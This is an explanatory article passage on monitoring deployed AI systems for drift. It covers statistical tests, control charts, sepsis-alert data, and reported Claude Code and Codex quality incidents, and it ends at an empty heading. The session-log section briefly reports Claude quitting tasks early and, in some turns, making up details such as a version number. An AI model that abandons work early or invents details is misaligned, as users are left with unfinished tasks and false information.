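Repeating a test with fixed questions isolates drift in the answers, but each question needs more than one reply because replies vary from run to run. In *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026) ask each question many times in fresh sessions, group replies that mean the same thing, and calculate the share of replies in each group. They then compare these shares with those from a later set of replies.

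One of their questions describes a borrower who pays €24,000 a year on debts out of an income of €60,000. Under the rules in the prompt, 40% is a medium risk. The model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, sometimes answered "high" instead. Suppose that it says "medium" 90% of the time at launch and 70% of the time a month later, and "high" otherwise. The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences:

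½ × (|0.9 − 0.7| + |0.1 − 0.3|) = 0.20.

It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no reply in common. A second measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, compares each distribution with the midpoint between them:

divergence = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m), where m = (p + q)/2.

It also runs from 0 to 1, and here it is 0.047. Total variation is easier to interpret because it is the share of replies that would have to change groups for the distributions to match.

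The team can't tell from either number whether the system has improved, because both would be the same if the model had gone from 70% "medium" to 90%. For questions with a known answer, the team can instead measure the error rate, which is the distance from a distribution with all its weight on the correct reply. In this example, the error rate rises from 10% to 30%.

How replies are grouped matters a great deal. When Garcia-Lorite and Merino asked for the best music album in 20 words, one set of 50 replies contained 23 different texts, all naming the same album. Software that compared the raw texts would have counted 23 different answers instead of one. In the borrower test, some replies began with "high risk" but later gave the correct classification. Scoring only the first classification would count these replies as errors, although the model was right every time when the whole reply was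 considered.

Small samples also produce apparent drift. If a model gives its most common answer 82% of the time and a team asks the same question 50 times on each of two dates, the difference between the two shares has a standard error of 7.7 percentage points, so a distance of 0.10 could easily be chance. Garcia-Lorite and Merino describe a response as having changed when its share moves by more than six points. That threshold is convenient for describing an experiment but would produce many false alarms in weekly monitoring.

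A team can compare each week with the week before or with a fixed baseline. Comparing consecutive weeks helps date a sudden change, but it misses slow ones. If 1% of replies move to a different group each week, each weekly distance is only 0.01, but the distance from the baseline reaches 0.20 after 20 weeks.

### When the correct answer changes

Neither method would detect the council's new collection day, because residents would ask about recycling as often as before and the assistant would still answer "Thursday". *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) states that nobody can identify a shift from unlabelled inputs if only the relationship between inputs and correct outputs changes. To detect such a shift, somebody has to grade recent answers against current facts.

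Random grading can be slow to reveal such a change. If 1% of questions are about recycling, a sample of 400 contains only about four of them, and the overall error rate rises by about one point. But many of these changes are scheduled. The council knows when it will move the collections, and a tax office knows when new rates apply. They can list these dates and check the affected answers on the day, which is faster than waiting for a statistical signal.

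### Why frequent tests raise false alarms

A test at the 5% level raises a false alarm in one out of 20 cases where nothing has changed. A team that runs one every day can expect about 18 false alarms a year (365 × 0.05). If the daily results are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a 30-day month is 79% (1 − 0.95^30).

The same problem arises when a team keeps adding data to one test and checks the result each time. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated this with an ordinary confidence bound that should fail at most 10% of the time. The bound stayed within that limit when they checked it once, at a sample size chosen in advance. When they rechecked it as data arrived, the share of runs with a false alarm soon exceeded 10%. Farran (2026) writes in *When Your Model Stops Working* that a test rechecked this way will eventually raise a false alarm even if the model is perfectly stable.

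*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) measured how often repeated testing raises false alarms in a realistic setup. The test compared a model grader's recent scores with human labels and ran again whenever a new score arrived. It raised false alarms in 75% of simulated streams where nothing had changed, and in 67% on a second dataset.

The simplest remedy is to require stronger evidence from each test. A team can keep the chance of any false alarm in a year of daily tests below 5% by using 5% divided by 365 as the significance threshold for each test. A day's result must then be about 3.8 standard errors from the baseline instead of 1.96. The team needs almost three times as many graded answers to keep the same chance of detecting a rise, according to the sample-size formula given earlier. This correction is also too strict when the tests share data, because it treats each test as a completely new opportunity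 for error.

### Control charts

Factories have long used control charts to detect drift. A control chart plots a measurement over time together with a limit, and staff investigate when a point crosses the limit. If an assistant's error rate is 5%, a weekly sample of 400 answers contains 20 errors on average, with a standard deviation of √(400 × 0.05 × 0.95) = 4.4. The traditional limit is three standard deviations above the average, or 33 errors. If the error rate stayed at 5%, a weekly sample would exceed this limit by chance only about once in ten years.

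This chart works well for sudden, large changes. If the error rate doubles to 10%, the chart has about an 86% chance of raising an alarm in the first week. If the rate rises only to 7%, the chance is about 14% a week, so the average wait is about seven weeks. The chart uses only the current week's count, even if the previous three were also high.

The cumulative-sum chart, which goes back to work by the statistician E. S. Page in 1954, adds up the excess. The team chooses an allowance, here 24 errors, halfway between the 20 it expects and the 28 it would see at a 7% error rate. Each week it applies the rule

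new sum = max(0, old sum + errors − 24),

and it raises an alarm when the sum exceeds 12. Suppose the next four samples contain 22, 27, 29 and 30 errors:

| Week | Errors in 400 answers | Errors minus 24 | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | −2 | 0 |
| 2 | 27 | +3 | 3 |
| 3 | 29 | +5 | 8 |
| 4 | 30 | +6 | 14 (alarm) |

No week exceeds the limit of 33 errors, but the four samples together contain 108, which is 3.2 standard deviations above the 80 the team expected. On average, this chart detects a rise to 7% in about four weeks instead of seven. The three-sigma chart is slightly quicker when errors double. Running both charts on the same grades requires no extra grading, but it slightly increases false alarms.

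The alarm limit sets the balance between false alarms and detection delay, the time between the start of a fault and its detection. Raising the limit from 12 to 20 makes false alarms about 20 times rarer but delays detection of a rise in the error rate to 7% by about two weeks. In a system that gives 100,000 answers a week, users would receive about 4,000 additional wrong answers in that time. A low limit is the better choice if investigating an alarm takes one engineer an afternoon, but the team may prefer to wait for stronger evidence if every alarm means withdrawing the product.

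A chart also needs a sound baseline and settings that suit the system. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) developed a cumulative-sum rule on GPT-4o mini and applied it unchanged to conversations with two other models. The rule detected six of 18 drifting conversations with Llama 3 70B and one of 18 with Gemma 3 12B. In ordinary conversations, performance began to decline with the first turn, so there was no healthy period to use as a baseline. A company that starts its chart a month after a faulty launch has the same problem, because its baseline will include the fault.

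The team should also decide in advance what to do when an alarm sounds. One participant in the NIST workshops described by Rao and colleagues said it was unclear what the plan is once someone detects an anomaly. Naveed and colleagues found that existing monitoring approaches largely automate observation and detection but leave much of the investigation and response to people. A sensible order is to confirm that the logging and the grader haven't changed, repeat the fixed questions, and then compare topic shares. If the answers to the fixed questions have gotten worse, the team can restore the previous version. Restoring it would not help if the only change is that users are asking harder questions.

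### Tests that allow constant checking

Statisticians have developed tests whose false-alarm guarantee holds however often someone looks at the results. They call them anytime-valid. One way to build such a test is as a betting game against the claim that the error rate is still 5%. The team starts with an imaginary stake of 1. For every graded answer, it multiplies the stake by 1.38 if the answer is wrong and by 0.98 if it is right. If the error rate really is 5%, the average multiplier is

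0.05 × 1.38 + 0.95 × 0.98 = 1,

so the team can't expect to gain. By a theorem that Jean Ville published in 1939, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is then at most one in 20. The team can check after every answer, for years, and raise an alarm if the stake reaches 20. The total chance of a false alarm stays at or below 5%.

With the four samples above, the stake is 0.6 after the first week, 1.8 after the second, 12 after the third and 104 after the fourth. This method therefore raises the alarm in the same week as the cumulative-sum chart.

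This guarantee makes detection slower when a system works well for a long time before it fails. In a normal week with 20 errors, the stake shrinks to 29% of its value. After ten such weeks almost nothing is left, and a rise in the error rate to 7% then takes about ten weeks to detect instead of two. The cumulative-sum chart avoids this delay because its sum never falls below zero. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a standard remedy of starting a new test at regular intervals and raising an alarm as soon as any test does. This weakens the guarantee. If the team starts a 5% test every week, the average time to a false alarm is at least 20 weeks. Raising that minimum to 200 weeks would require 0.5% tests.

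Li compared a betting test with the alternatives on the same data. The streams contained a grader's scores on a fixed set of human-labelled items, so only a change in the grader could change the scores. In some streams, Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which gives slightly higher scores, at item 300 of 1,200.

 The results were as follows, with the second dataset's figures after the slash:

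| Method | Streams with a false alarm when nothing changed | Streams in which it detected the new grader |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test, repeated | 75% / 67% | Not meaningful with so many false alarms |
| Relative of the cumulative-sum chart, tuned on 60 unchanged streams | 8% / 3% | 8% / 40% |
| Betting test | 3% / 3% | 97% / 83% |

The betting test detected the change after a median of about 500 items. It is Li's own method, and a chart tuned for small changes might have done better, but the ordinary test's result follows from its design and would recur elsewhere.

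### Alarms only for harmful changes

The betting game above assumes that the team knows the old error rate exactly. In practice, the team has estimated it from a sample. Podkopaev and Ramdas allow for this by raising an alarm only when

lower limit for the current error rate > upper limit for the baseline error rate + tolerance.

The lower limit is anytime-valid, so the team can update it continuously. The tolerance is the largest increase in the error rate the team is willing to ignore. A change in the requests or answers raises an alarm only if it increases the error rate by more than the tolerance, which makes the method far more selective than a stability index.

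This selectivity makes small rises in the error rate harder to detect. Suppose a team finds 50 errors in 1,000 baseline answers. The upper limit for the baseline error rate is then about 6.5%. With a tolerance of one percentage point, the alarm sounds only when the team can be confident that the current rate exceeds 7.5%, so a lasting rise from 5% to 7% would almost never trigger it. The version for gradual drift also averages over the whole period since monitoring began. After 50 weeks at 5% and ten weeks at 10%, that average is only 5.8%, so a team that wants to catch late faults should restart the calculation periodically.

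The method needs a steady supply of graded answers. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) reduce the number needed in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* by using the prediction-powered estimate described earlier. Poor labels from the model grader delay the alarm, but the guarantee against false alarms still holds, provided that the team uses only past data to decide how much to rely on those labels.

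In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) use no new labels. They train a second model to predict where the monitored model makes large errors, then choose a cut-off at which most of the cases it flags are errors. After launch, they raise an alarm if the share of flagged cases rises significantly. The second model can be quite inaccurate, as long as it usually ranks bad cases above good ones.

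They tested this on models that predict from US census data whether someone earns more than $50,000. They trained each model on one state's 2014 data, then tested it on data from the other states and later years. The method detected 48% of the harmful shifts, and only about 2% of its alarms were false. An alarm from this system would therefore deserve attention, but the lack of one would be only weak evidence that the model was still accurate. The guarantee also assumes that the second model doesn't start flagging more good cases after launch. The method can't detect the error about the council's new collection day, because the requests look the same as before and the second model has no information showing that Thursday is now wrong.

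There is some evidence that monitors for language models can raise alarms selectively, only when a shift is harmful. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) tested a monitor on a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, as it answered multiple-choice exam questions under various shifts. The monitor raised an alarm within 5,000 queries in every run with a harmful shift and in none of the others. Exam questions have answer keys, though, so the test avoided the most expensive part of monitoring a real assistant, which is judging whether its answers are correct.

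### Sepsis alerts at the start of the pandemic

One of the best-documented cases of drift in live use involves the Epic Sepsis Model, part of a widely used medical records system. The model scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs early treatment, and alerts staff when the score is high. In spring 2020, COVID-19 abruptly changed which patients were in hospital.

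Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, compared the alerts three weeks before and three weeks after each health system's first COVID-19 case:

| | Three weeks before | Three weeks after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 | −35% |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 | +43% |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% | More than doubled |

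If the share had stayed the same, the smaller number of patients would have produced about 620 alerts a day. Nurses at the University of Michigan said there were too many alerts, and the hospital switched them off in April, between three and four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient.

A control chart could have given an earlier warning. In the eight weeks before the first case, the share of patients with an alert averaged 9.0% and varied little, which puts the three-sigma limit at about 10.3%. One week after the first case, the share was 10.6%, above the limit. The number of alerts that week was an ordinary 911, because the number of patients in hospital was falling while those who remained triggered more alerts. A chart of the raw count would have stayed within its limit for another two weeks. Eight weeks is a short baseline, and the right chart is easy to choose in hindsight,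 but the example shows why a team should track rates as well as counts.

Even an early alarm would not have shown that the model had become less accurate. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and some of the additional alerts may have been correct. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, but they point out that hospitals had designed their response to alerts around bacterial sepsis, so even a correct alert might have led to the wrong treatment for a patient with COVID-19. Switching off the alerts was a reasonable response to an unmanageable workload, but without graded cases nobody could tell how many correct alerts the hospital lost.

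### Monitoring clinical AI in 2025 and 2026

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, and by August 2025 health organisations with 731 hospitals were using it. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tracked its performance over 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. They measured its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The new version's AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, and the old version's was between 0.65 and 0.84.

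The alert threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases differed widely between sites. On a scale from 0 to 100, it was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. Michigan would have missed more cases if it had used Emory's threshold. Even with a suitable threshold for each site, only 13% to 26% of the patients flagged had sepsis.

The unit of measurement matters here as much as it does for chatbots. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) examined the same version in 31,951 hospital stays. The result was 0.86 using each patient's highest score before sepsis began, and 0.62 using every score the model produced. A hospital that switched from the first method to the second between two reports would appear to have a failing model.

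Staff stop responding if too many alerts are false. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the sepsis model's alerts in 2023, partly because of alert fatigue and workload. Engineers who receive 18 false drift alarms a year may well react the same way.

*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* reports that in 2024 only 58.1% of a national sample of US hospitals monitored their AI systems after launch, and that most of those had no continuous drift detection. It also describes a COVID-19 diagnostic model whose AUROC stayed at about 0.70 over 19 weeks, ranging from 0.66 to 0.74 in different parts of that period. Whether such a range reflects drift or chance depends on the number of patients in each part, so a monitoring report should always include those numbers.

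Hospitals that monitor their AI systems have so far published little about their experience. The Mayo Clinic has put 17 of its own radiology algorithms into practice since 2019, but Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) write in *State of the AI* that it has only recently increased its focus on monitoring them. Other work is at an earlier stage. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, which cites earlier uses of cumulative-sum charts for medical AI, is a feasibility study done on computers rather than in clinics.

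Monitoring is harder when software reports normal chest X-rays without a doctor seeing them, because radiologists usually discover a model's mistakes when their reading differs from its own. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists re-read a random selection of the X-rays that the software has called normal. If the share of these results that are wrong doubled from 1% to 2%, radiologists would have to re-read about 2,300 X-rays in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting the change.

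## Faults that affect only part of the traffic

The charts and tests described so far track one error rate for the whole system. But many faults affect only some requests, such as those that reach one type of server or come from one version of an app. The overall rate then changes so little that weeks can pass before the operators notice. The detection delay runs from the start of the fault until the operators conclude that something is wrong, which can be long after the first user complains.

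### Why the overall error rate barely moves

Suppose an assistant normally gets 5% of answers wrong, and a fault raises this to 50% for the requests it affects. Both rates are assumptions, because Anthropic published no error rates for the incidents described below. If the fault affects a share s of the traffic, then

overall error rate = (1 − s) × 5% + s × 50% = 5% + s × 45 points.

The table applies the earlier sample-size formula to this rate. The first three shares come from one of Anthropic's incidents.

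| Share of graded answers affected | Overall error rate | Graded answers needed in each period |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18% | 5.08% | about 1.1 million |
| 0.8% | 5.36% | about 60,000 |
| 16% | 12.2% | about 235 |
| 100% (the affected slice alone) | 50% | about 15 |

(For the last row the formula gives 12, but it is slightly too optimistic for such small samples.)

Because the formula divides by the square of the rise, halving the affected share roughly quadruples the number of answers to grade. A team that grades 400 answers a week would need almost three years to collect 60,000. Grading 15 answers from the affected slice would be enough, but a random sample of 400 contains only about three answers from that slice, so the team has to know which slice to draw from.

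Averaging over time has the same effect. If 16% of requests go wrong for one hour, the share affected over the week rises by only about 0.1 percentage points.

### Three server faults in August and September 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three overlapping faults in the servers that run Claude. Anthropic uses three kinds of chips and also offers its models through Amazon's Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI, so one model can run on several setups.

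The first fault began on 5 August, when some requests to the model Sonnet 4 started going by mistake to servers meant for a coming version that could take in much longer texts. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, misrouted many more. The share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. On Bedrock it peaked at 0.18%.

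About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted, which could happen even if only a small share of requests were misrouted. If each request had a 0.8% chance of being misrouted, someone who sent 45 requests would have a 30% chance of being affected at least once. In practice the routing was "sticky", so follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server. Some people therefore got a long run of poor answers while others saw nothing unusual.

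The second fault began on 25 August with a misconfiguration on servers that use Google's TPU chips. Claude occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, or made obvious syntax errors in code. The third came from code that engineers deployed at about the same time. It exposed a bug in the compiler, the software that translates programs for the chips, and Claude sometimes dropped the most likely next word from its list of candidates. This depended on how many requests a server was handling together, and even on whether debugging tools were switched on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

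Anthropic was already using benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance metrics. Its engineers also did spot-checks and released changes to small "canary" groups first. Anthropic says these checks missed the faults mainly because the evaluations were noisy and Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a damaged step could still lead to an acceptable result. The canary groups may also have been too small, since a fault at 0.8% affects only about eight answers in a group that produces 1,000.

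Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, after the complaints became more frequent and persistent. It therefore took about three weeks or more to detect the routing fault. Negative reports spiked on 29 August, the day of the load-balancing change, but engineers didn't immediately connect the two. The reports were also confusing because each fault produced different symptoms on different models and platforms.

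Anthropic seems to have recognised one of the faults in one part of the traffic before it dealt with the other parts. IsDown's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* (2025) reproduces a notice from 29 August that Opus 4.1 had given worse answers from 25 to 28 August and that Anthropic had reversed the responsible update for that model. The dates match those of the stray characters, which kept appearing in Sonnet 4's answers until 2 September.

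The public learned about the routing fault even later. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a series of notices on its status page, first gave the fault's dates on 9 September, 35 days after the fault began. It gave the end date as 4 September. According to the later postmortem, engineers deployed the fix on that date and finished rolling it out to Anthropic's own platforms and Vertex AI by 16 September. The rollout on Bedrock was still under way when the postmortem appeared.

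### What engineers could not read

Privacy rules slowed the investigation because Anthropic limits how and when its engineers can see conversations, especially those that users haven't reported. Anthropic's *Data usage* page from August 2025 says the company kept feedback transcripts from Claude Code for only 30 days, so a transcript sent on 5 August was due for deletion at about the time engineers deployed the fix.

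Similar limits still applied in May 2026. After a user rates a Claude Code session, Anthropic uploads the transcript only if the user explicitly agrees, and it never asks organisations with a zero-retention agreement. If a fault affected only those organisations, engineers would have few or no transcripts to search for it.

These rules protect people who paste confidential code or personal details into a chat, but developers can still look for faults without reading conversations. Software can record the server, app version and settings used for each request, and check every answer for a specific symptom. After the incident, Anthropic added tests for unexpected characters to its release process. Such a test can be very sensitive, because correct answers to English questions hardly ever contain stray Thai characters. Suppose these normally appear in one answer in a million, and a fault raises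 the rate to one in 1,000. In a week of 100,000 answers, the software would find about 100 cases instead of none, without anyone grading the answers.

Anthropic also promised evaluations that could better distinguish working systems from broken ones, tools for investigating user reports without giving up privacy, and continuous quality tests on the systems that serve users.

### Three changes to Claude Code in spring 2026

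The next faults appeared in the software around the model. One began on 26 January 2026 and ended on 28 January, when the Claude Code team reversed the change that caused it. Thariq, a member of the team, confirmed the fault in a discussion of an outside test that ran Claude Code on 50 programming tasks a day. In the same discussion, a co-author of the benchmark SWE-bench objected that 50 tasks were too few and recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day. The standard error can be as large as 7 percentage points with one run of 50 tasks. With 300 tasks run five times, it is at most 1.3 points, provided the runs are independent.

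A longer series of problems followed between March and April, when three separate changes made Claude Code worse, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks before it acts, from high to medium. At high effort, Claude had sometimes thought for so long that the app looked frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort was slightly less intelligent but much faster on most tasks. Anthropic explained the change in the app, but users soon reported that Claude seemed less intelligent. Anthropic first tried to make the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default, so it reversed the change on 7 April. The tests had detected the loss of quality, but Anthropic had underestimated how much users would mind.

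The second change contained a bug. On 26 March, Anthropic began clearing Claude's older reasoning from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, to make them cheaper to resume. The software was meant to do this once per session but did it at every later turn, so Claude gradually lost track of why it had made its earlier choices. Users saw Claude forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. Some also reached their usage limits sooner, which Anthropic attributes to the same bug.

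This bug passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff, partly because it affected only sessions that had been idle. Two unrelated experiments also made it harder to find. One ran only inside the company, and the other suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. It called idle sessions a corner case, but one user in the Hacker News thread *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* replied that leaving a session for over an hour was routine, because they might take a break or do other work while a task ran.

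Finally, on 16 April, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt limiting Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final response, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. During the investigation, engineers removed individual lines of the prompt and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. They withdrew the limit on 20 April.

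The table shows how long each fault in the two incidents lasted. These durations are upper limits on the detection delay, because a team has to recognise a fault before it can fix it.

| Fault | Requests affected | Began | Fixed or reversed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong servers | 0.8% to 16% of Sonnet 4 requests | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 |
| Stray characters | Some requests to three models | 25 August | 28 August to 2 September | 3 to 8 |
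| Lost candidate words | Some requests to Haiku 3.5, possibly two other models | 26 August | 4 to 12 September | 9 to 17 |
| Lower default effort | Claude Code users who kept the default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
| Lost reasoning | Claude Code sessions after an idle hour | 26 March | 10 April | 15 |
| Length limit | Claude Code with three models | 16 April | 20 April | 4 |

None of the changes in 2026 affected the API, so the hourly one-letter requests that Chauvin and colleagues sent to APIs would not have detected them.

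Another user in the Hacker News thread asked why the continuous tests that Anthropic promised in September had not caught the new faults. Anthropic's report gives only part of the answer, which is that its evaluations did not reproduce the problems at first. Continuous tests detect a fault sooner only if they include the conditions that trigger it. Anthropic's tests probably missed the lost reasoning because automated tests usually open a fresh session for each task, so no session sits idle for an hour.

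### The analysis of 6,852 session files

While Anthropic was investigating, one of its customers tried to measure the decline and posted a complaint on GitHub in early April. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* links the account to Stella Laurenzo, senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reports that the complaint was widely shared and that many users suspected Anthropic of weakening Claude to save computing power. Anthropic told Axios that it had lowered the default effort but denied that a shortage of computing power was the reason.

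The original analysis is by benvanik (2026), in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*. Ben Vanik had Claude write it from the logs of four software projects. It covers 6,852 session files from 30 January to 1 April, with 234,760 tool calls, the individual actions in which Claude opens a file, edits one or runs a command. The main measures all got worse:

| Measure | 30 January to 12 February | 13 February to 7 March | 8 to 23 March |
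|---|---|---|---|
| File reads per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files Claude had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| Visible self-corrections per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

The analysis also tracked how often Claude rewrote whole files, used the word "simplest" or admitted mistakes. It measured prompts per session, computing costs and the user's wording as well. Signs of frustration appeared in 5.8% of prompts before 8 March and 9.8% afterwards. A script that stopped Claude from quitting early was triggered 173 times in 17 days, and never before 8 March.

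Claude Code began hiding Claude's reasoning in early March, so Vanik had to estimate its length from the length of the signature attached to each block of reasoning. In 7,146 blocks where the text was still visible, longer text went with a longer signature (a correlation of 0.97). By this estimate, the median block shrank from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 by the end of that month.

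Reads per edit is a good usage signal, because software can count it without judging whether the code is correct. But several features of the data make the decline hard to interpret:

- In February, Vanik ran one to three sessions at a time. In March it was five to ten or more, across ten projects, and requests to the model rose from about 1,500 to 119,000. Different work could change the number of files that Claude needs to read.
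- The baseline was short and unsteady. Reads per edit fell from 21.8 in the last week of January to 6.3 in the next, a drop of 71%. The fall from 6.6 to 2.0 that the analysis treats as evidence of a decline is 70%.
- Vanik wrote the script in response to the behaviour it blocks. The zero before 8 March may only mean that nothing was counting yet.

Anthropic's later account supports some of the analysis's conclusions and contradicts others. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code and posts on Hacker News as bcherny, replied directly to the analysis.

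| Conclusion of the analysis | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|
| Claude Code got worse in March | Confirmed, with two causes that month |
| Less reasoning was the cause | Partly confirmed: one change shortened reasoning and the other discarded it |
| The decline began in February | Not in the April report, whose first change dates from 4 March |
| Quality fell as Anthropic hid the reasoning | According to Cherny, this affected only the display |
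| The length of reasoning depends on server load | Anthropic denies that a lack of computing power was behind the changes |

The match in the second row is weaker than it looks. Vanik wrote in the same thread that he used maximum effort, in which case the lower default would not have affected him. The bug with idle sessions began on 26 March, so it overlaps with only the last week of his data. Cherny suggested that the February decline came from a different change, since from 9 February the model adjusted the length of its thinking by default. Vanik said he had turned that off too. His February figures therefore remain unexplained, and the change in his work is as plausible a cause as any.

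The fourth row shows how easily an outsider can pick the wrong cause. Anthropic hid the reasoning in stages between 5 and 12 March, just after it lowered the default effort. The session files clearly recorded when the reasoning was hidden, and the analysis built its timeline around that change.

Cherny also investigated complaints from another user, who had sent five transcripts. The system's records showed that this user had chosen high effort for every request. Cherny found no reasoning in the turns where Claude had made up details, such as a version number, while the turns with long reasoning were correct. He suspected that Claude was reasoning too little and suggested a setting that fixed the amount of reasoning in advance. The user tried it and still got poor results. Five transcripts are too few to show how common the problem was, and the April report does not list it among the causes.

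Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, concludes that the complaints reflected real problems but that the models were not to blame. This is correct for the three faults Anthropic confirmed.

### Smaller slices and false alarms

A team can look for faults that affect only part of the traffic by grading each slice separately, but this produces more false alarms. For example, five models, four platforms and ten topics make 200 slices. If the team tests each slice every week at the 5% level, it can expect ten false alarms a week when nothing has changed.

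The objection is weaker for severe faults, because a team can detect them with a much stricter rule. Suppose it grades 15 answers from each slice each week and raises an alarm only if at least six are wrong. If the normal error rate is 5% in every slice, the chance of a false alarm anywhere among the 200 slices is about 1% a week, or roughly one false alarm every two years. A fault that raises a slice's error rate to 50% would have an 85% chance of triggering an alarm in the first week.

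The workload is a bigger obstacle, because this plan requires 3,000 grades a week, or 150 hours at three minutes each. It also works only for severe faults. If the error rate in a slice doubled from 5% to 10%, the rule would have only about a 0.2% chance of raising an alarm in a given week. Combining slices saves work but dilutes the fault again.

The slices also have to match the fault. If misrouted requests are spread evenly over all topics, dividing the traffic by topic won't reveal them. Before 26 March 2026, few people would have thought to grade sessions separately by how long they had been idle. But the engineers who changed the handling of idle sessions knew those sessions were different, so the team can use a record of changes to choose which slices to examine.

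### Logging changes and releasing them gradually

A useful change log records when each change took effect, what it altered and which requests it could affect. The team can then compare those requests with the rest in one test instead of 200. If Anthropic had plotted user reports next to such a log, the load-balancing change would have stood out on 29 August.

Dates alone aren't enough to identify a cause when changes come close together. Anthropic made three relevant changes within five days in August 2025. OpenAI tried to reduce this problem that autumn, when users complained about its coding agent, Codex. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the team removed more than 60 feature flags (switches that turn parts of the software on or off) and was removing another 80.

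In a gradual rollout, a company first gives a change to a small, randomly chosen group and keeps everyone else on the old version. Both groups are exposed to the same news, deadlines and busy hours, so a lasting difference between them is probably due to the change. A gradual rollout also limits the damage from a bad change. Suppose a change would double the error rate from 5% to 10% in a system that gives 100,000 answers a week. Releasing it to everyone would cause 5,000 extra wrong answers a week, compared with about 50 if it were released to 1% of users. That 1% would still receive about 1,000 answers a week, more than the 430 that must be graded from each group to detect the increase.

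Dilution is still a problem when the team compares random groups. If the new version fails on only 0.8% of its requests, the team needs about 60,000 grades from each group, unless it compares only the affected kind of request across the two groups. For the bug that erased Claude's reasoning, that would have meant comparing resumed sessions under the old and new versions.

A rollout can also end too early. Anthropic's routing fault affected 0.8% of requests for 24 days, until a different change made it much worse. After the second incident, Anthropic promised gradual rollouts, a wider set of tests and "soak periods", when a change runs for a while before the company extends it. The promise covers any change that could trade off against intelligence. That would include a lower effort setting, but engineers might not have seen a routine load-balancing change as a risk to quality.

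Both companies also decided to have their staff use the same software as customers. Anthropic wants more of its employees to use the exact public version of Claude Code, because its internal version had made the bug harder to notice. OpenAI moved all internal use of Codex to the public setup during its investigation.

### Comparing slices that should be equal

Some slices of traffic should have the same error rate. Anthropic, for example, says it aims to give users equally good answers whichever chips handle their request. A team can test this by sending the same questions to each type of server at the same time, so it doesn't need a baseline from an earlier month. Under the assumptions used above, 100 questions would produce about five wrong answers on a healthy group of servers and 50 on a faulty one.

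Comparing error rates in ordinary traffic is less reliable. A bank that uses Claude through Bedrock asks different questions from a student using the app, so the error rates can differ even if neither system has a fault.

OpenAI combined the two approaches in its Codex investigation. The team ran the same tests on each type of hardware and found slightly worse results on some older machines. It also trained models to predict whether users would keep using Codex, based on details such as the app version, the time of day and the hardware that handled their requests. The models gave some support to the hardware finding, and OpenAI removed those machines. The team found no single large fault that could explain a steady decline.

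Tibo also describes an error in the way Codex selected words, which sometimes made it switch languages mid-sentence. OpenAI estimates that this affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. If the same share of answers was affected, a team would need about 600,000 grades in each period to detect the effect in the overall error rate, given the error rates assumed above. Users noticed Codex switching to Korean and reported it. By then, OpenAI had improved its feedback command so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that had produced it. The team was soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day.

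## Who can see the errors and who is required to look

OpenAI's engineers could trace a complaint about Codex to a particular machine because the company ran the whole system and heard directly from its users. When a hospital or benefits office uses an AI system, the evidence about one wrong answer is usually spread across several organisations, some of which have no duty to share it.

### One wrong answer from four positions

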